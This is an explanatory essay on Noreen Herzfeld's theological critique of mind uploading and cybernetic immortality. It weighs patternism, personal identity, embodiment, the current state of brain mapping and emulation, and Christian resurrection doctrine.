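# Noreen Herzfeld's critique of transhumanism, mind uploading and cybernetic immortality

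## Noreen Herzfeld and the hope of living on in a computer

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists hope to live on through mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, which would copy the pattern of a person's brain into a computer. Noreen Herzfeld, an American computer scientist and theologian, has argued since the early 2000s that such a copy would not save anyone from death. She contrasts uploading with the Christian doctrine that God will raise the dead as embodied persons.

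Herzfeld was a computer scientist before she became a theologian. She grew up Lutheran, studied mathematics and music at St. Olaf College, and by 1982 had master's degrees in mathematics and computer science from Pennsylvania State University, according to ZRS Koper, a Slovenian research centre where she is a senior fellow. She then taught computer science at St. John's University and the College of St. Benedict in Minnesota. While teaching artificial intelligence there, she began to wonder why people want to make computers in their own image, when computers are most useful for things people do badly. She spent a sabbatical on the question but made no progress because she was approaching a question about human values as a mathematician, she recalls in Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 67*, a podcast interview. The question reminded her of the words "in our image" in Genesis, which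 led her to study theology at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, where she finished her doctorate in 2000. She returned to Minnesota as the Nicholas and Bernice Reuter Professor of Science and Religion. She had long been a Quaker by then, having left the Lutherans as a graduate student, partly because of praise bands. She also belongs to an AI research group at the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, according to AI and Faith's *Noreen Herzfeld, Ph.D*.

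Herzfeld first wrote about survival by computer in a 2002 chapter, "Cybernetic Immortality versus Christian Resurrection", in a volume on the resurrection by theologians and scientists. She followed it with *More than Information* (2005), subtitled "A Christian Critique of Cybernetic Humanism", and *Human-directed Evolution* (2012). In 2016 she reused the title *More than information* for a journal essay against "a new dualism". Two critical responses appeared the same year. She then wrote *Must We Die* (2017), on transhumanism and the fear of death; the essay "Ghosts or Zombies" (2022); and a book, *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), about divine and human relationship in an age of robots.

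Hopes for a technological cure for death take two quite different forms. Radical life extension keeps the biological body and greatly lengthens its life by slowing or repairing ageing. Cybernetic immortality means surviving indefinitely as an uploaded mind, without the body. In Patheos' *Radical Life Extension* (2024), the theologian Ted Peters lists both as options to choose from, alongside natural death and the resurrection of the body. In *Human-directed Evolution*, Herzfeld similarly distinguishes transhumanists who want relief from pain, sickness and ageing from those who hope to defeat death itself. A person can hold both hopes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of uploading, has also written books on keeping the natural body healthy, including one subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

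### Out of the body, clump by clump

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave uploading its classic description in *Mind Children* (1988). He had considered improving the body instead, but thought this unpromising because flesh survives only within a narrow range of conditions and neurons are slow. Drozdek (2015), in *On Cyberimmortality*, quotes the book's claim that even a genetically perfected human being would be a "second-rate kind of robot". Moravec most wanted to save what people have learned. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes learning as a faster kind of evolution, which stores its results in the changeable connections between nerve cells. Those connections are lost when someone dies, and Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes Moravec's judgement that this "wanton loss of knowledge and function"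 is the worst thing about personal death.

Moravec imagines an operation in which the patient stays awake and the surgeon is a robot. The robot's hand divides into finer and finer branches, ending in billions of fingers small enough to work on individual cells. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, an online summary, describes these fingers closing off blood vessels as they go to limit the mess. Sensors on the fingertips record the electrical and chemical activity of a small clump of brain tissue, and the robot's computer uses the recordings to build a program that reproduces what the clump does.

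The next step is a test, which Moravec's reposted essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes in detail. Patient and surgeon first check the simulation for accuracy. The surgeon then puts tiny relays between the edges of the clump and the rest of the brain, and gives the patient a button. While the patient presses it, the relays disconnect the living neurons and connect the simulation in their place. When the patient lets go, the neurons take over again. There should be no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the idle clump, and starts on the next one. This continues until none of the old brain remains, without the patient losing consciousness or even their "train of thought". Finally, the surgeon disconnects the computer from the old body and installs it in a new one, in whatever style, colour and material the patient likes.

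The button makes the story persuasive because it lets the patient, rather than an observer, compare life with and without each piece of brain. If no single swap makes a difference, it is hard to say when the patient died, even though every neuron is gone by the end.

Moravec also allows for a quicker method, in which a machine scans the whole brain at once, without surgery, and builds the new person from the scan. He expects people to object that the machine has only made a copy and that the real patient is still lying in the scanner. He rejects this objection based on his theory of what a person is.

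### The person as a pattern

Moravec defends pattern-identity, which defines a person as the pattern and process going on in head and body, whatever machinery supports them. He writes, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He rejects what he calls the body-identity position, that a person survives only if the stuff of the body does. Others call pattern-identity "patternism", and Kurzweil has said that he would rather be known as a "patternist" than a materialist.

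The main argument that a person could live on in a computer begins with the fact that a living body constantly takes in new matter and sheds old. Most of a person's atoms today are not the ones they had some years ago, yet nobody concludes that the earlier person has died. Being the same person over time therefore cannot depend on keeping a particular collection of atoms. Their arrangement lasts, changing slowly enough for us to recognise it, much as an eddy in a stream keeps its shape while the water runs through it. Kurzweil therefore defines personal identity by "semipermanent" patterns of matter and energy. He reasons that if we already survive one complete change of material, we could survive another, into more durable material.

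Living on in a computer need not involve a soul moving from one body to another. Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the views of Moravec, Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler, compares the mind to the shape of a ball. The shape is distinct from the ball and cannot exist without one, but a second ball can have exactly the same shape. Similarly, a mind is the information-processing structure of a body, so it always needs a body, but not any particular one. Steinhart adds that Kurzweil prefers the term "brain uploading" to avoid any dualism of mind and body, and that these writers mostly want better bodies rather than no body at all. This bears on Herzfeld's argument that a person is more than information, because she accuses them of that dualism.

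Steinhart also argues that uploading could work in practice. He expects computing power to grow until some machine can process more information than a human body does, and such a machine could run a mind. The growth can level off eventually, as long as it passes the human level first. Meanwhile, he expects techniques for reading brains to improve until someone can map a brain synapse by synapse and build an artificial one from the map. On his account, if the artificial body carries the same pattern, it is the same person.

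Only that last step is a matter of philosophy rather than engineering. Steinhart points out that it is equivalent to a puzzle made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body, taking it apart as it does so, and a machine on Mars rebuilds the body atom for atom out of new material. The puzzle is whether the traveller has arrived on Mars or has died and left a replica. Anyone who thinks the traveller has arrived should think the same of someone who wakes up in a computer. Steinhart reports that philosophers split evenly on the question in a 2009 survey, so patternism is contested but hardly eccentric.

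People who hold this view accept some strange consequences. If the pattern is the person, then two machines running the same pattern are both that person, at least until their experiences have made them different enough. Kurzweil writes that the copy is you, and "there are now two of you". Moravec thinks copying would be useful. A mind could travel through space as a message on a laser beam, live for a time in a robot at the other end, and on its return merge its new memories with those of the version that stayed at home. Copies kept in many places would make permanent death very unlikely. Kurzweil writes that until now we have died when our hardware crashed, but once people have moved into their machines, "we will be software, not hardware", and staying alive will depend on making frequent backups.

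### The dead, and the dates

None of this helps people who died before anyone could scan them. Moravec suggested that a powerful enough computer could work backwards from all the evidence left in the present, simulate the pasts that might have produced it, and recover the people who lived in them. He thought such a machine might be made out of a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star. Kurzweil has said that he will use technology to bring back his father.

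Tipler, of Tulane University, took the idea furthest in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where he called theology "a branch of physics". DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, traces his argument. Tipler defines life as information processing and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for human. Such a program can run on any suitable hardware and will last as long as the hardware does. In Tipler's view, intelligent probes must therefore carry minds away from the Earth before the Sun dies and, over an immense time, turn the matter of the universe into a single information-processing device.

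Tipler expects the universe to end by collapsing to a point, which he calls the Omega Point. He borrowed the name from the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who used it for the fulfilment of history in Christ. In Tipler's physics the Omega Point is an infinite computer, and the minds running on it could experience eternal life even though the universe has an end. It would also have enough spare capacity to recreate the dead. In her encyclopedia article *Theology and Technology*, Herzfeld summarises the claim that some society in the distant future will emulate alternative universes and that each of us will reappear in one of them. This is conceivable because Tipler defines human beings as finite. As Steinhart explains, each body is only finitely complex, and any past civilisation contained a finite number of bodies, so a large enough finite machine could reproduce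 the whole civilisation.

Tipler places resurrection billions of years in the future, but Kurzweil expects an end to mortality this century. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and treats it as one instance of a wider law of accelerating technological progress. This acceleration leads to what he calls the Singularity, when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence and people merge with their technology. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that there would be no mortality by the end of the twenty-first century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the Singularity in 2045, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Herzfeld writes that he has predicted "a series of ever-receding dates" for uploading, though she does not list them, and the two dates given here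 are still in the future.

### What Christians mean by resurrection

Moravec and Tipler both use the word "resurrection", which has a definite meaning in Christianity. In the Apostles' Creed, Christians profess belief in "the resurrection of the body" ("flesh" in the Latin), and in the Nicene Creed they look for the resurrection of the dead and the life of the world to come. The fullest statement of this belief in the New Testament is chapter 15 of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, some of whom had been denying that the dead rise.

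Paul argues that the dead will rise because God raised Jesus, who is the "first fruits" of the dead, as the first sheaf is of a harvest. If there is no resurrection, he says, then Christ did not rise either, and the Corinthians' faith is useless. To explain what sort of body the dead will have, Paul compares the buried body to a seed. A farmer sows a seed, not the grown plant, yet the plant grows from it. In the same way, a perishable body is buried and an imperishable one rises; a "natural" body becomes a "spiritual" one. Both are bodies, and Paul uses the same Greek word, *sōma*, for each. But the change is drastic, since he insists that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God and that even people still alive at the end must be changed.

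Mercer points out in *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics* that a Jewish understanding of body and mind as a unity lies behind this. The hope also extends beyond individuals to the place where they will live. Orthodox Christians expect a new heaven and a new earth, which the *Introduction* to a group of articles in the journal *Zygon* calls "a new physical creation". God does the raising. According to CTNS's *Resurrection*, an account of the volume in which Herzfeld's 2002 chapter appeared, science may help people picture a risen body, but believers expect one because God has promised it. Her argument for resurrection over technological survival depends on this.

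### Three readings of the image of God

The other doctrine Herzfeld relies on comes from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in the divine image, in Latin the *imago Dei*. The text does not explain what this image is. In *Creating in Our Own Image*, Herzfeld (2002) sorts theologians' answers into three groups and finds the same three-way division among artificial intelligence researchers, who were trying to make something in their own image.

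The oldest answer is a property that each human being has, most often reason. Herzfeld calls this the substantive reading. David Cairns, a historian of the doctrine, claimed to find it in every Christian writer up to Aquinas, which Herzfeld considers a slight overstatement. She pairs this reading with symbolic AI, the early attempt to write down thought as symbols and rules. Researchers of that school believed that any matter that could hold the right patterns could hold intelligence, and Herzfeld traces patternism back to them in her encyclopedia article.

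Biblical scholars of the twentieth century mostly preferred a functional reading, in which the image of God is something people do. Gerhard von Rad, a German scholar of the Old Testament, noted that the Hebrew word for image can mean a statue, and that ancient kings put up statues of themselves in provinces they did not visit, to show who ruled there. In his reading, human beings are God's deputies on earth in the same way, and the whole person, including the body, is the image. The counterpart in computing is a program designed to do a job rather than to think as people do. Herzfeld's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine.

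The relational reading comes chiefly from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who focused on two phrases in the passage that others had overlooked. God says "let us make", and Barth took the plural to show that there is relationship within God, between the persons of the Trinity. God also makes human beings "male and female", so they too exist from the start as more than one. Herzfeld explains that for Barth the image is the relationship itself, first with God and then with other people, rather than a capacity for relationship, which someone might have alone. She sees a parallel in the Turing test, where a machine counts as intelligent only if it can hold a conversation with someone.

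## Herzfeld's argument that a person is more than information

Herzfeld's 2016 essay *More than information* begins with physics. In her summary of it, CTNS's *J.K. Russell Research Conference with Noreen Herzfeld, More than Information*, she notes that many scientists now take information, rather than matter, to be the bedrock of the universe. It seems to follow that a person, too, is essentially information. Herzfeld thinks this leaves out most of what a person is. She took the case further in "Ghosts or Zombies" (2022), and went over that chapter's main points with Ted Peters in an interview, Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?* (2023). As numbered premises, the argument runs:

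1. Uploading assumes that the self is the mind alone, and that the mind can come apart from its body.
2. A brain never stops changing, so there is no single pattern to copy, and copies from different times would be rival claimants to be the same person.
3. Human thought and feeling depend on the body, so a mind without one would not be a human mind.

Herzfeld concludes that whatever ended up in the computer would not be the person who had hoped to live on there. Calling uploaders dualists only describes what they believe, so her case that the belief is false depends on her arguments about copies and the body.

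### A ghost that needs a machine

Herzfeld calls the belief "neo-Cartesian" after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are two substances. The one difference, she tells Peters, is that Descartes thought the soul existed before the body, while transhumanists want it to exist afterwards. This is a mistake about Descartes, since the doctrine that souls exist before their bodies is Plato's. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes wrote that God must create the rational soul specially, because it cannot arise out of matter, and that we have no reason to think it dies with the body.

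Descartes and the transhumanists agree that the self can outlast the body but disagree about what the self is. Descartes's soul is a thing in its own right and could exist without any matter, whereas Kurzweil's pattern always needs something to carry it. Steinhart compares this to the way a shape needs a ball. A person living in a computer would still have a body, made of chips. A patternist can therefore deny being a dualist in Descartes's sense. Moravec even defined the person as the process in "head and body", although the surgeon in his story copies only the brain.

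Herzfeld also makes a weaker charge. In *Your Brain Is Not a Computer* (Christianity Today, 2018), she objects to the "quasi-Cartesian" belief that what matters about us is "entirely separable from our body". If this means separable from our current body, it describes uploaders fairly, since anyone who expects to move into a computer must think a person can leave the brain behind. But patternists say so themselves, and naming their view after an unpopular philosophy does not refute it. Herzfeld still has to show that a person needs this body, or at least a body of this kind.

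Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, give a more careful diagnosis, in which describing people as information is not itself the problem. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes people this way ("We are our information") and still dismisses transhumanism as full of "fanciful and fictional claims". In Floridi's account everything that exists is informational, so there is no separate realm of information for a mind to escape to. Burdett and Leung find a similar thought in the hylomorphism of Thomas Aquinas, who followed Aristotle in holding that a living thing is one substance made of matter and form, and that the soul is the form of the body. Aquinas's word for matter taking on form was *informatio*.

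Burdett and Leung reject the transhumanist picture of information as a divine spark trapped in the physical world, which the right technique could set free. They compare it to Gnosticism, the ancient teaching that spirit must escape from matter, and to docetism, the teaching that Christ only seemed to have a body. Herzfeld, too, speaks of "Gnosticism revisited". The comparison fits Moravec's contempt for "jelly" better than it fits his plans, since a robot is as material as a human being. Aquinas will not persuade a patternist either, since the patternist can reply that a form found in one piece of matter could also exist in another.

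### Scanned at 25 and at 75

Herzfeld asks whether she should download her brain while she is young and knows everything, or when she is old and has more memories. She considers doing both and asks, "But then, which one is me?"

Suppose a woman has her brain scanned at 25 and again at 75. She dies soon after the later scan, and someone runs both. On the patternist's account, each copy is the woman as she was when scanned, because it has exactly her pattern at that age. The woman at 25 and the woman at 75 were one person, because her pattern changed slowly in between. If both copies are the same person as her, they are the same person as each other. Yet they could argue with each other. One remembers fifty years, and perhaps children, that the other knows nothing about, and someone could switch one off while the other kept running.

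The patternist might say that only the older copy is the woman, because it continues from where she stopped. But suppose the file from age 75 were unreadable. The younger copy would then be the only candidate, and it would resemble a woman who had lost fifty years of memories, whom we would normally still count as the same woman. It would be odd if her survival depended on whether a different file could be read. A patternist could instead accept both copies as the woman, but that gives up identity in the ordinary sense, because one person cannot be two people. Kurzweil has written as if a copied person became two, yet in *The Singularity Is Near* he argues that a scanned copy of him would be someone else, and that destroying the original would be the end of him. He relies instead on replacing the brain gradually.

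The brain's constant change, which Herzfeld stresses, is a smaller problem than duplication. People change all their lives without ceasing to exist, and patternists have allowed for slow change in their theory from the start. For them the timing of a scan is a practical matter, and the best time would be as late as possible or, for someone developing dementia, before too much has been lost. Herzfeld also points out in Christianity Today that the copy would start to diverge from her "the minute they unhook you", though this is true only if she survives the scan.

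Gradual replacement, as in Moravec's operation on a conscious patient, avoids the question of when to copy because the process is continuous. It also leaves only one candidate for being the patient at the end. But by then the patient is a program, and whoever holds the program can run it twice, so the woman's problem could return as soon as the next day.

Parfit gave a more radical answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, rather than identity. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and transplanting each half into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that he had survived. When both work, he cannot be both people, and nothing favours one over the other, so strictly speaking he is neither. But Parfit argued that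 a double success could not be a failure, because his relation to each person contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. We confuse identity with continuity because they normally occur together.

On this view the woman does not need to know which copy is "me". At 25 she can look forward to the younger copy's life much as she looks forward to her own. At 75 she has more reason to care about the older copy, since the younger one shares nothing of her last fifty years. Transhumanists usually promise that you yourself will go on living, which Parfit does not. He offers something he thinks is about as good, partly because he thinks ordinary survival amounts to less than we suppose. Herzfeld's question therefore weakens the claim that the copy and the original are identical, but it does not affect Parfit's view. It also raises a problem for resurrection, since a God who can remake the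 dead could presumably remake someone twice.

### Gut feelings, card games and warm welcomes

Herzfeld's case for the body begins with the gut, which she calls a "second brain". The gut contains many neurons and exchanges signals with the brain, so she argues that a scan of the brain alone would miss part of what makes us who we are. This is a fair point about how much an uploader would have to copy, but a weaker one about identity. Most of the gut's neurons manage digestion, and nobody thinks a patient becomes a different person after having a colon removed or a small intestine transplanted.

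Emotion is more important to her argument. When you hear a rustle in the undergrowth on a hike, she says, your heart races and adrenaline surges before your cerebral cortex identifies the noise. She concludes that a mind without a body could not feel emotion, and so could have neither human-like intelligence nor compassion. She says that someone who sees another person's trouble and merely calculates a response is behaving like a sociopath.

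She relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio for the link between emotion and intelligence. His best-known evidence comes from a card game that he, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described in 1994. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but the $100 decks carry heavier fines. Ten cards from a $100 deck lose $250 overall, while ten from a $50 deck gain $250. Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to the $50 ones. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain, kept returning to the losing decks, although their intelligence and memory were normal.

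In 1997 the same group measured how much players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such reaction, and even those who worked out which decks were bad kept choosing badly. Damasio argues that the body's reactions mark some options as dangerous and so guide our reasoning.

Later researchers disputed this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more closely and found that most already knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well, so they may not have needed a bodily hunch. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer opened with a run of wins. Patients with the same kind of brain damage then played about as well as healthy people, which suggests that they had struggled to unlearn a first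 impression. Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal cord injuries, whose brains receive much less feedback from the body, and found that they also played normally.

Even if Damasio is right, the experiments do not fully support Herzfeld's argument. The patients who chose badly had healthy bodies and damaged brains, so the results connect emotion with good decisions but leave open whether emotion needs a body outside the brain. Damasio suggested that the brain can sometimes bypass the body and run an "as if" version of the body's reactions. He still thinks bodies matter a great deal. A review in Undark (2021) of one of his later books reports his view that artificial intelligence is limited because it leaves the body out.

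The other evidence comes from language. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that we understand abstract things through bodily experience. We speak of a warm welcome or a cold shoulder because we have felt the warmth of people who held us. We say prices "rise" because we have watched the level climb as we filled a glass. If they are right, much of our thinking depends on having had a body.

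The theologian Victoria Lorrimar used this work in 2019 to ask how uploading would affect understanding and worship. She argued that no mind in a computer could be human, because human minds come in human bodies. Stories and liturgies work on us through our bodies, so an uploaded believer might find them hard to follow. But Lorrimar did not conclude that theology forbids uploading. An uploaded person would remember having a body and might still understand the old metaphors, as people who lose their hearing late in life usually keep their speech. New experiences would also produce new metaphors, as phones have given us "swipe left".

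### Copying the body as well

Transhumanists can reply that the body could be simulated too. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted that an uploaded mind would need a body, since so much of our thinking concerns physical needs and desires, and he imagined a virtual one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly proposed simulated bodies that would give uploaded people the same sensations as ordinary ones. If emotion requires a pounding heart, the computer could supply the signals that a pounding heart sends to the brain.

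This reply greatly weakens Herzfeld's argument from the body. At best, the argument now shows that uploaders would need to copy more than the brain. It still poses a problem for people who want to escape the body's weaknesses, because tiredness, hunger and fear helped make them who they are. The more of these a simulation leaves out, the less it resembles the original person. But people change in such ways without dying, and an uploader could keep hunger and leave out cancer.

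Herzfeld has two further answers. She tells Peters that she wants touch and sex that are real, messy and vulnerable, and that simulated versions would not do. This is a reason not to want an uploaded life, but it does not show that the person living it would be someone else, and a robot body could touch real things. In Christianity Today she says that she would be "a very impoverished thing" in a computer, which comes close to conceding that she would survive there, since an impoverished Herzfeld would still be Herzfeld. She also doubts that the thing in the computer would be conscious. If it were not, nobody would have survived, however good the simulation of the body, and her objection would be decisive. But the evidence from gut neurons and gambling patients does not establish that it would lack consciousness.

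### From a fly to a human brain

Herzfeld also objects to uploading on practical grounds. In 2018 she said, "I don't think it's going to happen." A brain has billions of neurons, each of which may connect to thousands of others, and the connections keep changing. Researchers have made considerable progress since 2018, though mostly with very small animals.

*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that appeared in September 2026. It includes more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that only samples had been mapped for larger animals.

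| Animal | Neurons | Largest map at the level of single connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | the whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | over 166,000 | the whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with some 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked |

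The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, but mapping a human brain at that price would still cost more than $8 trillion. A wiring diagram also does not show how the neurons behave. Researchers have to record that in a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

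Their survey distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from emulation, which reproduces the causes inside it. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. Uploading requires emulation, and the biggest recent brain models do not come near that standard for any individual. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, but no one has mapped a whole mouse cortex connection by connection, so the simulation cannot be a copy of any one mouse's cortex.

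Engineers have also begun to give simulated brains simulated bodies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body with 87 joints. The fly finds food, stops to groom itself and eats, but it largely lacks the things Herzfeld cares about, such as learning, hormonal changes and internal states like hunger. Two weeks after the company announced its fly, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton showed that a model of a worm's nervous system could also learn to make a virtual fly's body walk (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*), so lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly.

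Scientists quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expect full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish within three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. If they are right, Herzfeld's practical objection will not last. Experiments could also test her argument from the body. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unsettled whether an emulation must include the rest of the nervous system and the body, and expect modelling and experiment to decide. An emulated brain that worked normally without a body would count heavily against her argument. If emulations failed until they included hormones and a gut, she would be right about what human thought requires, though uploaders could then try to copy those too. Scientists still disagree about whether brains compute thought at all, a question debated in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational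 machines, so what are they?* (2026).

Better scanning would not solve the problem of the two copies. The problem cannot yet arise in the form Herzfeld gives it, because mapping a brain's connections currently requires preserving the brain after death and cutting it into very thin slices, so a woman scanned at 25 could not live to 75. But one scan would be enough to make any number of copies, so if uploading worked, Herzfeld's puzzle would become a practical question about who owns the house.

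An experiment also could not show whether the person had survived. A perfect emulation of the woman would remember her childhood and sincerely insist that the procedure had worked, even if she had died and it was only a replica. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey.

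## Herzfeld's argument for resurrection over technological survival

Herzfeld would think uploading was the wrong choice even if it worked and the person in the computer really was the person who had been scanned. In the Patheos interview, Peters asks whether radical life extension, cybernetic immortality or the resurrection of the body is most authentically Christian. Herzfeld replies that the answer is obviously resurrection, because Paul treats the resurrection of Jesus as the template for everyone else's. She compares what the Gospels report about Jesus with what uploaders hope for themselves.

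### Changing horses

Uploaders hope to avoid death, and Moravec's patient does not even lose consciousness. Herzfeld says that Jesus, by contrast, "did not cheat death". He died, and his resurrection neither undid his death nor avoided it, because God created a new future for him beyond it. She quotes the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, who denied that Jesus in dying just "changed horses and rode on", a phrase that describes Moravec's patient well.

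The contrast is weaker if the person dies before the scan, as present methods would require, because that person has died as surely as Jesus did. But the distinction between resuscitation and resurrection still applies. John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, draws it in Miles's *Interview with John Polkinghorne* (2020). He says Lazarus was resuscitated, because Jesus brought him back to the same kind of life and he later had to die again. Resurrection takes a person through death into a new creation, where there is no more dying. A dead person whose scan ran on a computer would be more like Lazarus than like the risen Jesus, since she would be back in this world and dependent on equipment that could fail.

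Herzfeld also stresses that Jesus came back with a body. He eats and drinks, and he still has his crucifixion wounds, which show that this is the body that died, though God has changed it. She says that Thomas put his hand in the wound. In John's Gospel, Jesus only invites him to, and Polkinghorne points out that Thomas answers "My Lord and my God" without touching him. Polkinghorne adds that the disciples did not recognise Jesus at first, so the change must have been considerable. Herzfeld thinks uploading would continue only "one part of our self".

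The wounds of the risen Jesus are weaker evidence of continuity than they seem, because an exact replica would have had them too. The empty tomb in the Gospels is stronger evidence, because it suggests that God transformed the corpse rather than making a matching body. But most of the dead will have no corpse left to transform, since their atoms will have passed into soil, plants and other people.

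### More life, but not eternal life

In her encyclopedia article, Herzfeld calls uploading a "do it yourself" salvation, closer to magic than to religion. She told Christianity Today that it appeals to people in Silicon Valley who have given up religion but still want an afterlife, and so try to create one. Christians expect God to raise them and do not think they could raise themselves.

But doing something ourselves does not make it wrong. Herzfeld points out that Jesus sent his followers out to heal the sick, and she has no objection to ventilators or dialysis. Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen, who write on religion and transhumanism, suggest that God could use cryonics, the freezing of the dead, to bring about the resurrection. Cootsona, in *“But I Still Love Technology…” (An Easter Meditation)*, calls this "a pale analogy" at best, because God's promise does not depend on any technology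 lasting.

Herzfeld's stronger point is that uploading offers "more, but not eternal, life". A mind in a computer lasts only while someone maintains the computer. Tipler would disagree, since he thinks minds could experience an infinite future at the Omega Point. But Christians mean more than a very long time when they speak of eternal life. Polkinghorne describes it as an endless exploration of God. In *Transhumanism, Immortality, and Transcendence*, Sławkowski-Rode (2023) similarly argues that transhumanists misrepresent what people hope for in an afterlife.

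Ted Peters adds in Patheos that endless life without redemption would be a curse. In Genesis, God sends Adam and Eve out of Eden before they can eat from the tree of life and live for ever. Peters reads this as a mercy, because it kept them from sinning and suffering for ever. Uploaded people, he argues, would take their cruelty and anxiety with them. He also quotes the scholar Neela Bhattacharya Saxena, who objects on Buddhist grounds that cybernetic immortality promises "only more of the same".

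A person may want more of the same, such as another thousand years of ordinary life, while accepting that eternal life would be better and hoping for both. If the computer eventually failed, an uploaded Christian would die like anyone else, and God could raise her then. To show that a Christian should refuse uploading, Herzfeld needs to show that it would do some harm in the meantime.

### Water, bread and wine

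Uploading might harm people by cutting them off from the ways they meet God. According to the Christian doctrine of the incarnation, God became human in Jesus. In her Beatrice Institute interview, Herzfeld says that God took on flesh, with its pain and death, to have a full relationship with us, and so made the body holy. She also appeals to Genesis, where God calls creation "very good". In *Human-directed Evolution*, she asks whether technology could make us better than "very good".

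The sacraments continue this contact through physical things. Worshippers feel the water of baptism and taste the bread and wine of communion. Lutherans hold that Christ is bodily present "in, with, and under" what they eat and drink, as well as in words and memories. Herzfeld thinks transhumanists would see little point in physical sacraments if they could have the same experience in their minds alone. She concludes that a distinctively Lutheran transhumanism is "unlikely if not anathema".

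Peters had asked Herzfeld to answer as a Lutheran would. Her fellow Quakers traditionally practise neither water baptism nor communion with bread and wine, and she says that God spoke to her out of their silence. Few Christians would say that Quakers have no relationship with God. If people with bodies can have that relationship without the sacraments, it is harder to argue that losing the sacraments would separate an uploaded person from God.

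The incarnation is a better basis for her argument, because Quakers and Lutherans can both appeal to it. It implies that contempt for the body is a mistake, which counts against Moravec's description of the body as "jelly". But it does not rule out a human being living in some other kind of body. Herzfeld supplies the missing step when she tells Peters that being a unique self requires a body. In Christianity Today, however, she gives the resurrection of the body a weaker meaning, that each of us will remain a separate being after death instead of dissolving into God. An uploaded mind could also be a separate being, so her theology still depends on her disputed claim that a person needs a human body.

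### Niebuhr on insecurity and pride

Herzfeld's other main source is Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian who published *The Nature and Destiny of Man* in two volumes in the early 1940s. She says that anyone who reads her work "will see Niebuhr all over it".

Niebuhr begins with the mismatch between our short animal lives and our ability to imagine and want the infinite. This ability lets us see how vulnerable we are, which makes us anxious. He does not consider this anxiety a sin, because a person could respond to it by trusting God and accepting limits. More often we try to make ourselves safe by gaining power, but no amount is ever enough, so we take more and harm other people. Niebuhr calls this pride, by which he means a refusal to accept that we are creatures, something deeper than vanity. Human power cannot cure our finitude, he says, and "only God can solve this problem".

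Herzfeld applies this to technology in general and to transhumanism in particular. In her summary for CTNS, she calls uploading an illusory hope for "an immortality of our own making" and says any real hope lies "beyond the scope of history". She thinks grand ideas about what we can achieve also damage our sense of self and our capacity to love one another. Kurzweil's advice to make frequent backups fits Niebuhr's description well, because a person who makes a second copy in case the hardware crashes then worries about losing both.

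But people also wear seat belts because they know they are vulnerable, and nobody calls that pride. Niebuhr's account suggests a distinction, since he condemns those who seek security "at the expense of other life". A woman who wanted to see her grandchildren grow up, and took nothing from anyone else to do it, would not obviously be guilty of pride. Whether uploading is a sin of pride therefore depends partly on what it takes from other people.

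Herzfeld thinks people who used technology to go on living would deprive later generations of a good deal. She asks what resources she would use by staying on that "could better serve future generations". This is a serious objection to radical life extension, since people who lived for centuries would keep needing food and houses. It is harder to assess for uploading, because nobody knows how much electricity and hardware a mind in a computer would need. If each mind needed little, it might take little from later generations, although people might then make a great many copies.

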